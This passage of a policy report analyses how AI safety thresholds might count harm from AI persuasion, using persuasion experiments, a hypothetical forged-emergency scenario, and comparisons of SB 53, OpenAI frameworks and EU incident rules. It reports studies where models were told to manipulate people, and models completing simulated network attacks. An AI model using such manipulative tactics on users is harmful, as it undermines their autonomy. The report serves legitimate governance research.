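The effects varied a lot by subject. On investments, both versions of the model changed more minds than the flip cards did and persuaded more people to stake their bonus. On public policy, both changed more minds and won more petition signatures, but did not significantly affect donations. On health, the version told to manipulate reversed more opinions than the flip cards, but neither version significantly affected what people did. A model could therefore change beliefs without changing costly behavior.

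The researchers also counted manipulative tactics in the conversations about public policy. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to use them and 8.8% when it was not. But the model was usually no more successful with those instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the large number of comparisons. Even so, a company that counted manipulative sentences would learn little about how much harm they did.

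A developer couldn't put these results straight into a severity estimate, for two reasons. First, the researchers compared the model with flip cards that were also one-sided, so they measured the extra effect of a conversation, not the whole effect of a false message. Second, they reported odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 raises a 50% chance of acting to 67%, but a 1% chance to only about 2%, so a developer would also need to know how many people would have acted anyway.

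The study also did not involve severe harm. Tricking participants into a dangerous decision would be unethical, so the worst possible outcome was a poor choice about a small bonus. Akbulut and colleagues did not test effects on groups, or the use of a model to write propaganda for other people to spread, as in the forged chemical warning. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a summary of the study, King (2026) also cautions that behavior in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behavior outside it.

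### From changed minds to signed petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran a larger pair of experiments to test whether AI could persuade people to act. They had 14,779 adults in the UK talk to models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 for seven minutes on average. The models tried to get them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. People in the control group talked to a model about something neutral, such as recycling.

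The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on the petition page. The conversations also raised donations to the organization behind the petition by about £0.08 per person in the first experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The most surprising result was that those that most increased support for a petition did not win the most signatures. The correlations between effects on attitudes and effects on signing were only 0.05 and 0.18, and neither was statistically significant. For example, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst of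 the eight strategies for getting them to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

With so few versions to compare, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But a weak correlation has a plausible explanation. The model changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while it mostly mobilized existing supporters to sign.

Any threshold based on false beliefs can miss cases where persuasion changes what people do but not what they believe. Suppose a man already believes that his local hospital is part of a conspiracy, and a chatbot persuades him to set fire to the building. His belief has not changed, so a test that measured only beliefs would detect no effect.

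*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments, with 76,977 people and 707 political issues, that give a better idea of how far beliefs can move. The average AI conversation moved people's opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The 9.4 points are an average shift, not the share of people who changed their minds. Everyone could have moved slightly, or a few people could have moved a long way. The persuasion did not depend mainly on lies. In fact-checking, 81% of the models' claims were rated more accurate than not, and telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. A threshold that treated all of this change as harm would mostly count people who had heard broadly accurate arguments.

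None of these experiments measured an injury, a lasting psychological illness, or more than a small financial loss. The participants were also paid for their attention. In ordinary life, few people may be willing to spend seven minutes being persuaded to sign a petition.

### Multiplying along the chain

To estimate the harm from a false message, an analyst can multiply four factors:

Harm = people reached × change in belief × chance of acting × harm per act

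Here, "change in belief" means the share of people who come to hold the false belief because of the message, and "chance of acting" means the share of those people who do something dangerous as a result.

Suppose 5 million people see a forged news report claiming that a flood evacuation order is fake. If 2% of them believe it, that is 100,000 people. If 5% of those believers stay home because of it, 5,000 people are in danger. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, the harm per act is 0.001 death-equivalents and the total harm is five.

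The 5 million might come from a website's traffic records, but the other three numbers are mostly guesses. The table shows what happens if all three are a third as large or three times as large.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Change in belief | 0.67 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| Chance of acting | 1.67% | 5% | 15% |
| Death-equivalents per act | 0.00033 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
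| Total death-equivalents | 0.19 | 5 | 135 |

Tripling three factors multiplies the result by 27. The middle estimate is a tenth of California's limit of 50, while the high estimate is almost three times the limit. An analyst could make a model pass or fail, as they wished, without choosing any obviously unreasonable number.

The errors might partly cancel. If they were independent, the combined range would run from roughly 0.7 to 34, entirely below 50, and would be about as likely to contain the truth as each factor's own range. But they may well not be independent, because a more frightening report could convince more people, make them more likely to act, and lead them to do more dangerous things.

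The total also depends on timing. If the flood came a month after the report, and only 40% of the change in belief remained, the total would fall from five to two. A forged report during an emergency is therefore more dangerous than the same report a month earlier, unless the earlier one keeps circulating.

Messages that reach more people also tend to persuade each person less. Experiments find large effects from conversations, but a report that reaches 5 million people is more like a written message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Combining the report's audience with the persuasiveness of a conversation would overstate the effect. If only 50,000 of the 5 million had a long conversation, and it convinced 10% of them, the total would be 0.25 death-equivalents.

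An analyst could measure actions instead of beliefs, which would avoid the problem of the man who already believed in the conspiracy. In the middle case, the report causes one extra dangerous act for every 1,000 people it reaches. But if 1% of people would have stayed home anyway, researchers would need about 160,000 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1%. The petition experiments had fewer than 10,000 responses each. A false message could therefore cause a disaster through an effect too small for any of these experiments to detect.

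The chain is still useful for showing which number matters and what evidence would change it. Before release, a developer should give the whole range and explain each factor. After an incident, investigators can replace the guesses with counts, starting with the number of people who stayed home and died.

### Dividing harm between two causes

An accurate death count would not settle how many deaths to attribute to persuasion. Suppose attackers contaminate a city's water supply, while someone else uses an AI model to spread the lie that the city's emergency bottled water is poisoned too. The attack alone would have caused 20 units of harm. The lie alone would have caused five, because frightened people would have avoided safe water. Together they cause 65, because residents who believe the lie refuse the bottled water and drink from the contaminated taps.

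Under but-for counting, an analyst removes one cause at a time. Without the attack, the harm would have been 5 units instead of 65, so the analyst attributes 60 to the attack. Without the lie, the harm would have been 20, so the analyst attributes 45 to the lie. The two amounts add up to 105 units, although only 65 occurred.

Separately, the two causes would have produced 20 + 5 = 25 units, so the extra 40 occurred only because they happened together. But-for counting attributes all 40 to the attack and then all 40 again to the lie.

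The *Shapley value* avoids this. To calculate it, an analyst adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. The attack adds 20 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its average is 40. The lie adds 5 or 45, so its average is 25. With two causes, this is the same as splitting the interaction equally.

| | Attack | Lie | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
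| Harm from each alone | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| But-for counting | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Shapley value | 40 | 25 | 65 |

An equal split is fair only in the sense that it favors neither cause. Someone could argue instead for dividing the 65 units in proportion to the harm each cause would have done alone, which would give the attack 52 and the lie 13. A company could end up treating persuasion as a major or minor risk depending on which split it uses.

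The Shapley value also requires investigators to estimate how much harm each cause would have done alone, whereas they can count the 65 units that occurred. If the lie alone would have caused 15 units instead of 5, its Shapley share would rise from 25 to 30. Its but-for figure would stay at 45, because that depends only on the total and on what the attack would have done alone.

Neither method should decide whether the incident as a whole was severe. If the units are deaths, the event killed 65 people, which is more than California's threshold of 50. But under the Shapley value, the shares are 40 and 25, so neither cause would reach the threshold. A company that applied the threshold to each share would conclude that nothing severe had happened. It would also have a reason to name as many causes as possible, since adding causes can shrink each share. When a disaster needs every one of its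 causes, three causes get a third each, and four get a quarter each.

It makes more sense to compare the total with the threshold once, and then use the shares to divide the harm between risk categories. But-for counting is still the right way to measure how much a safeguard would have helped. If a safeguard had stopped the lie but not the attack, it would have prevented 45 units of harm, not 25. A company can use both the shares and the but-for figures, as long as it never adds the but-for figures together.

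### Where to stop counting

These methods divide harm after someone has decided which causes to include. The frameworks suggest several ways to limit which effects of persuasion count, but each would leave out some real harm.

A company could count changed beliefs only when they lead to a named final harm, such as a number of deaths, psychological casualties or dollars lost. This would exclude ordinary political arguments but still include the forged chemical warning if people died in the panic. It would miss an election won through deception without violence, unless the company named that as a harm too. The company could do so because election results can at least be counted. For example, switching 10,001 votes is enough to overturn a majority of 20,000. A slow loss of trust in a health ministry would be harder to include because the harm comes later.

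Another limit is to count only the increase in harm over what would happen without AI. Google already does this for misuse risks, using a world without generative AI as its baseline. If a human forger could have written a chemical warning that killed 20 people, and the AI version killed 60, the model would be responsible for the additional 40. This avoids blaming AI for harm that propaganda would cause anyway. But it would miss harm in cases where AI replaces human work, such as a romance scam that a criminal used to run by hand and now runs with a chatbot, taking just as much money from the victims.

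The choice of baseline matters more as models become common. Google also considers whether other companies' models can already do the same thing with weaker safeguards. If they can, it may judge that its own model adds little risk. Suppose five companies offer equally persuasive models, and a criminal who uses one could just as easily have used another. Removing any single model would change nothing, so but-for counting would attribute no harm to any of the five, an undercount as serious as its overcount in the water attack. The Shapley value would assign each company a fifth of the harm. A baseline without any generative AI avoids the problem because it removes all five models at once.

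A company could also count persuasion only in defined high-stakes settings, as Google's critical level does. DeepMind's results support testing each setting separately, since success with investments did not predict success with health. But a list of settings can omit the one where the harm occurs. Akbulut and colleagues name mental health, companionship and romance as settings that researchers could still study. A list of finance, health advice and public policy might not cover a lonely person who talks to a companion chatbot every night and gradually stops taking medication because of it. Danger can also depend on the person rather than the setting, as Radsch's concern about children suggests.

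Limiting the length of the causal chain would be the simplest way to exclude remote effects. For example, a company could count harm only if no more than one person's decision came between the message and the injury. The European Commission's examples of indirect harm, such as a doctor who relies on a misread scan, would pass this test. But the deaths of hospital patients in the Fukushima evacuation would fail it, because officials had to order the evacuation and hospital staff had to move the patients. A false alarm that caused the same evacuation could kill just as many people, and those deaths would fail the test for the same reason.

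The number of steps also depends on how finely someone describes them. "The rumor spread and depositors withdrew their money" might be two steps or 10,000. It would be better to ask for evidence of every link. If investigators were 80% confident in each of four independent links, they would be about 41% confident in the whole chain, and could count 50 deaths as roughly 20 expected deaths. Long chains would then count for less unless the evidence was strong, without an arbitrary cutoff.

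Finally, a company could treat persuasion only as an amplifier of another event, such as an attack, a flood or a power failure. In the water example, it would record all 65 units under the attack and note that the lie had added 45 of them. Nobody could then count the same deaths under two categories, and the company would still learn that countering the lie would have prevented most of the harm. But this approach would miss every harm that begins with a false belief, such as a run on a sound bank or a panic over an imaginary chemical leak.

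Applying all these limits together would exclude almost every harm from persuasion. Requiring a named harm and an increase over a world without AI does the most to stop persuasion from absorbing everything else, while still allowing harms from false alarms to count. The amplifier rule works well for tallying harm when there is another event, but not as a condition for counting persuasion at all. For the forged chemical warning, investigators would use the 60 deaths to determine whether the incident was severe, and the additional 40 to determine how much of the harm to attribute to AI.

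## One emergency measured against current and alternative thresholds

Suppose someone releases a small amount of a toxic chemical in a city, and false reports of further releases spread online over the next two days. A person used a frontier model to write the reports and then posted them. The model had nothing to do with the chemical.

The event and its figures are hypothetical. Twelve people die, three of them in car crashes while fleeing releases that never happened, and 18 suffer serious injuries. Another 100,000 people have mild anxiety for six months. Property damage comes to $0.4 billion, and business closures cause $3 billion in lost output. The share of residents who trust official emergency warnings falls by six percentage points, based on surveys before and after the event.

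### The event under current rules

Under California's SB 53, the 30 deaths and serious injuries fall well short of the required 51. The property damage is less than half of the $1 billion threshold, and the lost output probably doesn't count as property. If each case of anxiety counted as a serious injury, the event would exceed the casualty threshold many times over, but that would be hard to argue for mild cases.

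None of these figures matters, because the model engaged in none of the conduct listed in the law. It gave no help with the chemical, and a person directed it when it wrote the reports.

If the model had instead given expert-level help with the chemical, whether the event met the threshold would depend on the figures, which would still be too low. But the developer might still have to report the event. The text of the law on CounselStack defines one type of critical safety incident as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", with no minimum for the harm. An attack that killed nine people but could have killed hundreds might therefore qualify. A developer could answer that a risk of more than 50 casualties materializes only when there are more than 50 casualties.

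The event falls far below the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the 30 casualties are 1.5% of the casualty threshold. The property damage and lost output total $3.4 billion, which is 1.7% of $200 billion.

The emergency could fall above or below the threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Twelve deaths are too few to meet it, so the result depends on the phrase "property damages or losses". The total is $0.4 billion if "losses" means only lost property, but $3.4 billion, more than three times the limit, if it includes lost output. OpenAI would also have to decide how much of that sum its model materially contributed to. The false reports fit the framework's harmful manipulation category, but that category has no tiers that would trigger a safeguard.

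Only the EU's incident rules clearly count the event. One death is enough if AI led to it "directly or indirectly", and three people died fleeing releases the model had made up.

Misuse of a model can probably cause a serious incident under the AI Act, even if the model did not malfunction. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", according to SpringLex (2024). A developer might object that the European Commission's draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and that a model that writes a convincing false report on request is performing as usual.

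A developer that has signed the Code of Practice would have ten days to report the deaths. In the Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, which could be months after the event. Even without the three deaths, the anxiety could make the event reportable. Mild anxiety is probably not a serious harm to health, but investigators would need to find only one person among the 100,000 who became seriously ill. The lost output and the fall in trust would not make the event reportable.

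| Rule | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not covered | The list of conduct |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not severe harm | "Thousands" of casualties or "hundreds of billions" of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Unclear | Whether "losses" include lost output |
| EU serious incident | Reportable | One death to which the model led "directly or indirectly" |

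### A combined score

One alternative is to convert every harm to death-equivalents and add them up. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, and its limits imply $20 million per casualty. At those rates, the event has 30 death-equivalents from casualties and 20 from property damage. The anxiety adds 50, at 30 DALYs per death, for a total of 100 before counting any lost output.

The score needs its own limit. It includes more kinds of harm, so keeping SB 53's figure of 50 would make the rule much stricter. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators handled a similar problem with rocket launches. The regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three. Allowing 50 death-equivalents each for casualties, distress, property damage and lost output would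 similarly give a limit of 200.

The table keeps everything else fixed and changes only the price of lost output.

| Lost output judged as bad as one death | Death-equivalents from lost output | Total score | Above 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 0 | 100 | No |
| $100 million, the low-end ratio in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 30 | 130 | No |
| $30 million | 100 | 200 | Exactly at the limit |
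| $20 million, the ratio in SB 53 | 150 | 250 | Yes |
| $13.7 million, the US value of a statistical life | 219 | 319 | Yes |
| $10 million, the ratio in xAI's 2025 framework | 300 | 400 | Yes |

The result depends on whether $30 million of lost output is worse than one death. Many economists would treat a dollar of lost income like a dollar of damage to a building, which would put the event above the limit. Others would give lost output less weight because it is spread across many people. If a million residents shared the $3 billion loss equally, each would lose $3,000, which is painful but much less severe than losing a home.

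The score also depends on when the loss is estimated. At $20 million per death-equivalent, it would drop to 200 if businesses later made up a third of the lost output. The event could therefore exceed the limit in an early report but fall below it in a later one.

The score does not include the fall in trust. Officials could include it by assigning it a monetary value, as Switzerland does, but that value would rest on even less evidence than the one used for lost output.

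Anterola, Ball and colleagues (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026) propose a common unit for comparing companies' thresholds. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the expected number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They add up the results across attack types, adjust the total for how widely the developer releases the model, and compare it with SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

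Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that a developer would have to cut effective access to a model with advanced hacking abilities to about 1.5% of the level under public access to keep expected annual harm below $1 billion. This implies that public access would cause roughly $67 billion of harm a year. They present the estimate as an illustration because many of the inputs are their own assumptions. They also note that their total covers a year of many attacks, whereas SB 53's limit applies to property damage from one incident. A combined score would need to resolve this difference in scope before anyone could compare it with a limit.

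When the same method was applied to biological weapons, the evidence was too thin to support any limit. There is even less evidence on how often AI-written rumors cause panics, so a combined score would be much more useful for investigating the chemical emergency afterwards than for predicting it.

### Separate cut-offs

Officials could set a separate threshold for each kind of harm to avoid adding different kinds together. The event would count if it passed any one threshold. In the next table, the thresholds for casualties and property damage come from SB 53, and the other three are invented examples.

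| Harm | The event | Cut-off | Share of cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| People with anxiety for six months | 100,000 | 200,000 | 50% |
| Property damage | $0.4 billion | $1 billion | 40% |
| Lost output | $3 billion | $5 billion | 60% |
| Fall in trust | 6 points | 10 points | 60% |

The chemical emergency reaches at least 40% of each of the five cut-offs but passes none. A factory explosion that seriously injured 51 people and did no other harm would count. Many people would consider the chemical emergency worse, but this design cannot reflect that.

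Separate cut-offs do have advantages. Assessors can check whether 200,000 people were ill without first agreeing on a monetary value for distress, and they can leave lost trust in percentage points. Koessler and colleagues note that many regulators in other industries set one limit for an individual's risk of death and another for accidents that kill a group.

The design still requires some value judgments. Setting the cut-offs at 50 casualties and $5 billion of lost output implies that the two are about equally bad, which values each casualty at $100 million. If the output cut-off were $2 billion, the event would qualify on lost output alone. But an error in one cut-off affects only one kind of harm, while a wrong price in a combined score affects every total that includes it.

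Officials could also add a rule for events that are moderately bad in several ways. For example, an event could count if at least three of its harms each passed half their cut-off. The chemical emergency would then qualify through casualties, lost output and lost trust. This rule is cruder than a score, but it doesn't require anyone to say how many points of trust equal a death.

### A lower tier with lighter duties

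The designs so far have only two outcomes, so an event just below the limit gets the same treatment as one that did no harm. Officials could add a lower tier. Koessler and colleagues suggest that passing a risk threshold might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough tests, without automatically stopping a release. Raman and colleagues likewise argue that some thresholds should lead to more risk management rather than a halt.

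Suppose the lower tier starts at a fifth of each cut-off: 10 casualties, 40,000 people with anxiety, $200 million of property damage, $1 billion of lost output and a two-point fall in trust. The chemical emergency exceeds all five. The developer would have to notify the regulator, test how easily its models produce forged emergency warnings, and fix any weaknesses that were inexpensive to fix. It could keep its models on the market while it did so.

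Many industries already use two risk limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. If a risk falls between the two, companies must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics consider this middle standard vague and say it can stifle innovation.

Regulators also disagree widely about where to set the limits. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the British limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances were a yearly chance of one in 10,000, above which the risk was unacceptable, and one in a million, below which it was acceptable. The Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels were 100,000 times stricter at both levels. Copying another industry's limits would therefore not settle where to set a lower tier for AI, which depends on how much caution people want.

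Lower tiers work less well for harms that are hard to measure. A two-point fall in trust is smaller than the 4.4-point margin of error for the difference between two polls of 1,000 people, so chance alone could easily trigger the lower tier. A six-point fall would be large enough to detect. Officials could leave trust out of the lower tier or require much larger surveys.

Anterola and colleagues propose several tiers for hacking ability. A model reaches the lowest tier when it completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget and a preset number of attempts. In their data, no model before 2026 had done this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. They chose any success as the threshold, rather than a success rate such as 5%, because a company would find it harder to dispute.

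Distress and trust have no such natural starting point, because some people are anxious before any event and trust rises and falls every year. But a developer could set a similar threshold for a model's abilities, such as whether it can write an emergency warning that trained dispatchers fail to identify as fake.

### Reporting without a deployment consequence

The least strict design requires a company to report secondary harm without restricting its models. The EU's incident rules already require much of this reporting for deaths and illness. If they were extended, the developer in the chemical emergency would also report the lost output and the fall in trust, and how it had estimated them.

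The Code of Practice already provides most of the reporting process needed to track secondary harm. The first report must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the model's part in it, as far as the developer knows. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This schedule suits secondary harm because the first report could record the number of deaths and a later one could record whether the anxiety had lasted. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes a form for these reports that the Commission issued in November 2025. Officials could add fields for lost output and lost trust to this form without designing a new system.

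The developer would first have to discover that its model wrote the false reports. Signatories have to review sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media, and make it easier for users and other companies to alert them. If the person had run the model on their own computer, its developer might never find out.

Since a report wouldn't block a release, a company would have less reason to choose the lowest estimate of lost output. The reports could also supply the data that a combined score lacks. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting evidence on near misses and small-scale harm because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

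The obvious weakness is that nothing has to change after the report, so a developer could describe the same kind of panic three times and keep the same safeguards. Regulators could also receive more reports than they can read. The European Commission raises this problem in its draft guidance and says that limiting the duty to serious incidents filters out information that needs no action.

The table shows how the event fares under the four designs.

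| Design | Result for the event | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score, limit of 200 | Between 100 and 400, depending on the price of lost output | The price decides the result |
| Separate cut-offs | Passes none of the five | Misses events that are moderately bad in every respect |
| Lower tier at a fifth of each cut-off | Passes all five, triggering notification and tests | Small changes in trust may be due to chance |
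| Reporting duty only | The developer reports all the harms it can estimate | Nothing has to change afterwards |

### The case for narrow thresholds

The main argument for a narrow threshold, made by OpenAI, is that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size. A team that spends a month studying a panic with 12 deaths has a month less to study a weapon that could kill thousands. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes a similar aim in SB 53, saying that the law's limits on which developers it covers reflect a desire to regulate systems that pose risks to the whole of society without burdening everyone else.

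*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the LessWrong post on OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion, replies that a company has to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems. If OpenAI waited for a panic that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, it would miss every chance to learn from smaller ones. A lower tier would address much of this objection while reserving the strictest measures for the worst outcomes.

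Narrow thresholds can also make the law more predictable. DLA Piper notes that the EU's draft guidance gives examples of serious harm to health but no specific parameters for it. Broader definitions would probably leave more terms without specific parameters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some researchers have proposed thresholds for harms such as deception and socioeconomic damage, but others see major difficulties in expressing these harms as risks that a company can manage.

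A narrow rule can still be unclear. SB 53 leaves "serious injury" undefined, and the words "or losses" in OpenAI's threshold make a $3 billion difference in the chemical emergency. A rule that explicitly counted anxiety lasting six months would be broader than SB 53 and easier to apply. The argument about certainty is much stronger against counting lost trust, which has no agreed unit or limit.

A third concern is gaming. Koessler and colleagues warn that any limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A combined score would make this easy, since a company could lower the result for the chemical emergency from 250 to 130 by changing one price. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies assign different steps of a causal chain to different assessors, which would make it harder for any of them to manipulate the total.

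Regulators could also set the prices. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. Narrow limits also have loopholes. Brookings reports that some observers worry developers will keep their training runs or revenues just below the levels at which SB 53 applies.

Finally, broad thresholds produce more false alarms. If each of five cut-offs had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly passed, there would be a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Delaying a useful model for months because of a faulty survey would be a serious mistake, while an unnecessary report would take some staff time. The case for narrow thresholds is therefore strong when passing one can block a release, and much weaker when it only requires a report.

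California's legislative history fits this distinction. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the most controversial parts of SB 1047, the earlier bill that the governor vetoed, including a shutdown switch for models, safety requirements before training, yearly audits, and penalties of up to 30% of a model's computing cost for repeated violations. These provisions all concern companies' duties and penalties rather than which harms count. A wider definition of harm might therefore meet less resistance if the attached duties were light.

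### The case for broad thresholds

Raman and colleagues want thresholds to account for reduced quality of life and financial losses as well as deaths, and for small harms that compound. In the chemical emergency, SB 53's categories cover 30 casualties and $0.4 billion of property damage, or 50 death-equivalents at the law's own ratio. Adding the anxiety and lost output brings the total to 250. The count would therefore omit four-fifths of the harm even if the model's conduct had been on the list.

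Koessler and colleagues would exclude some harms because a general-purpose model contributes slightly to an enormous number of outcomes, and a company can't be held responsible for all of them. They suggest that a threshold might cover only harm that stems directly from developing, deploying or using AI. In their example, harm caused by malicious users would count, but harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI would not.

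This rule is hard to apply to the three people who died fleeing. A malicious user caused their deaths, but only through the victims' own decisions to flee. Koessler and colleagues admit that the line can be blurry. They also say that companies and regulators should not neglect disinformation or social disruption just because these are harder to measure, and should develop metrics for them. Their position supports limiting how far to trace an effect more than it supports ignoring whole kinds of harm.

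A broader threshold would also cover attackers whose main aim is to provoke a reaction. Someone who wants to make people flee a city needs only a small release and a convincing lie, and safeguards designed to prevent mass casualties may not address the lie. An example threshold from Raman and colleagues that could apply here combines a significant increase in the spread of misinformation by malicious users with set levels of reach and engagement.

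OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release. This is reasonable for the false reports, because the same text could be harmless in a novel and dangerous during an emergency. But monitoring has to be fast. If the reports spread for two days and OpenAI banned the user on the third, the crashes would already have happened. Reach is also an imperfect measure, since a million people might see a false report and ignore it.

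Finally, Raman and colleagues argue that narrow thresholds prioritize speculative disasters over existing problems. They warn that focusing on advanced misuse can draw attention away from large-scale discrimination, the decline of democratic norms and harm from today's less capable models. The law firm Goodwin similarly describes SB 53 as a law about catastrophic risk "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

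Defenders of a narrow law can reply that other rules should handle these problems. Koessler and colleagues think limits on frontier developers are most justified when a single event causes large-scale harm and no company further down the chain could be held responsible. An employer that uses a biased hiring tool can be sued. In the chemical emergency, the person used the model directly, so there was no such company, and suing the person would be unlikely to recover much of the $3 billion. Under this test, there is a stronger case for covering the emergency in a frontier safety law than for covering most present-day harms.

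The narrow approach currently has more support in the United States. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework that builds on the emerging consensus among state laws, and those laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same way. If Congress adopted their definition, the federal law would exclude the chemical emergency for the same reason California's does.
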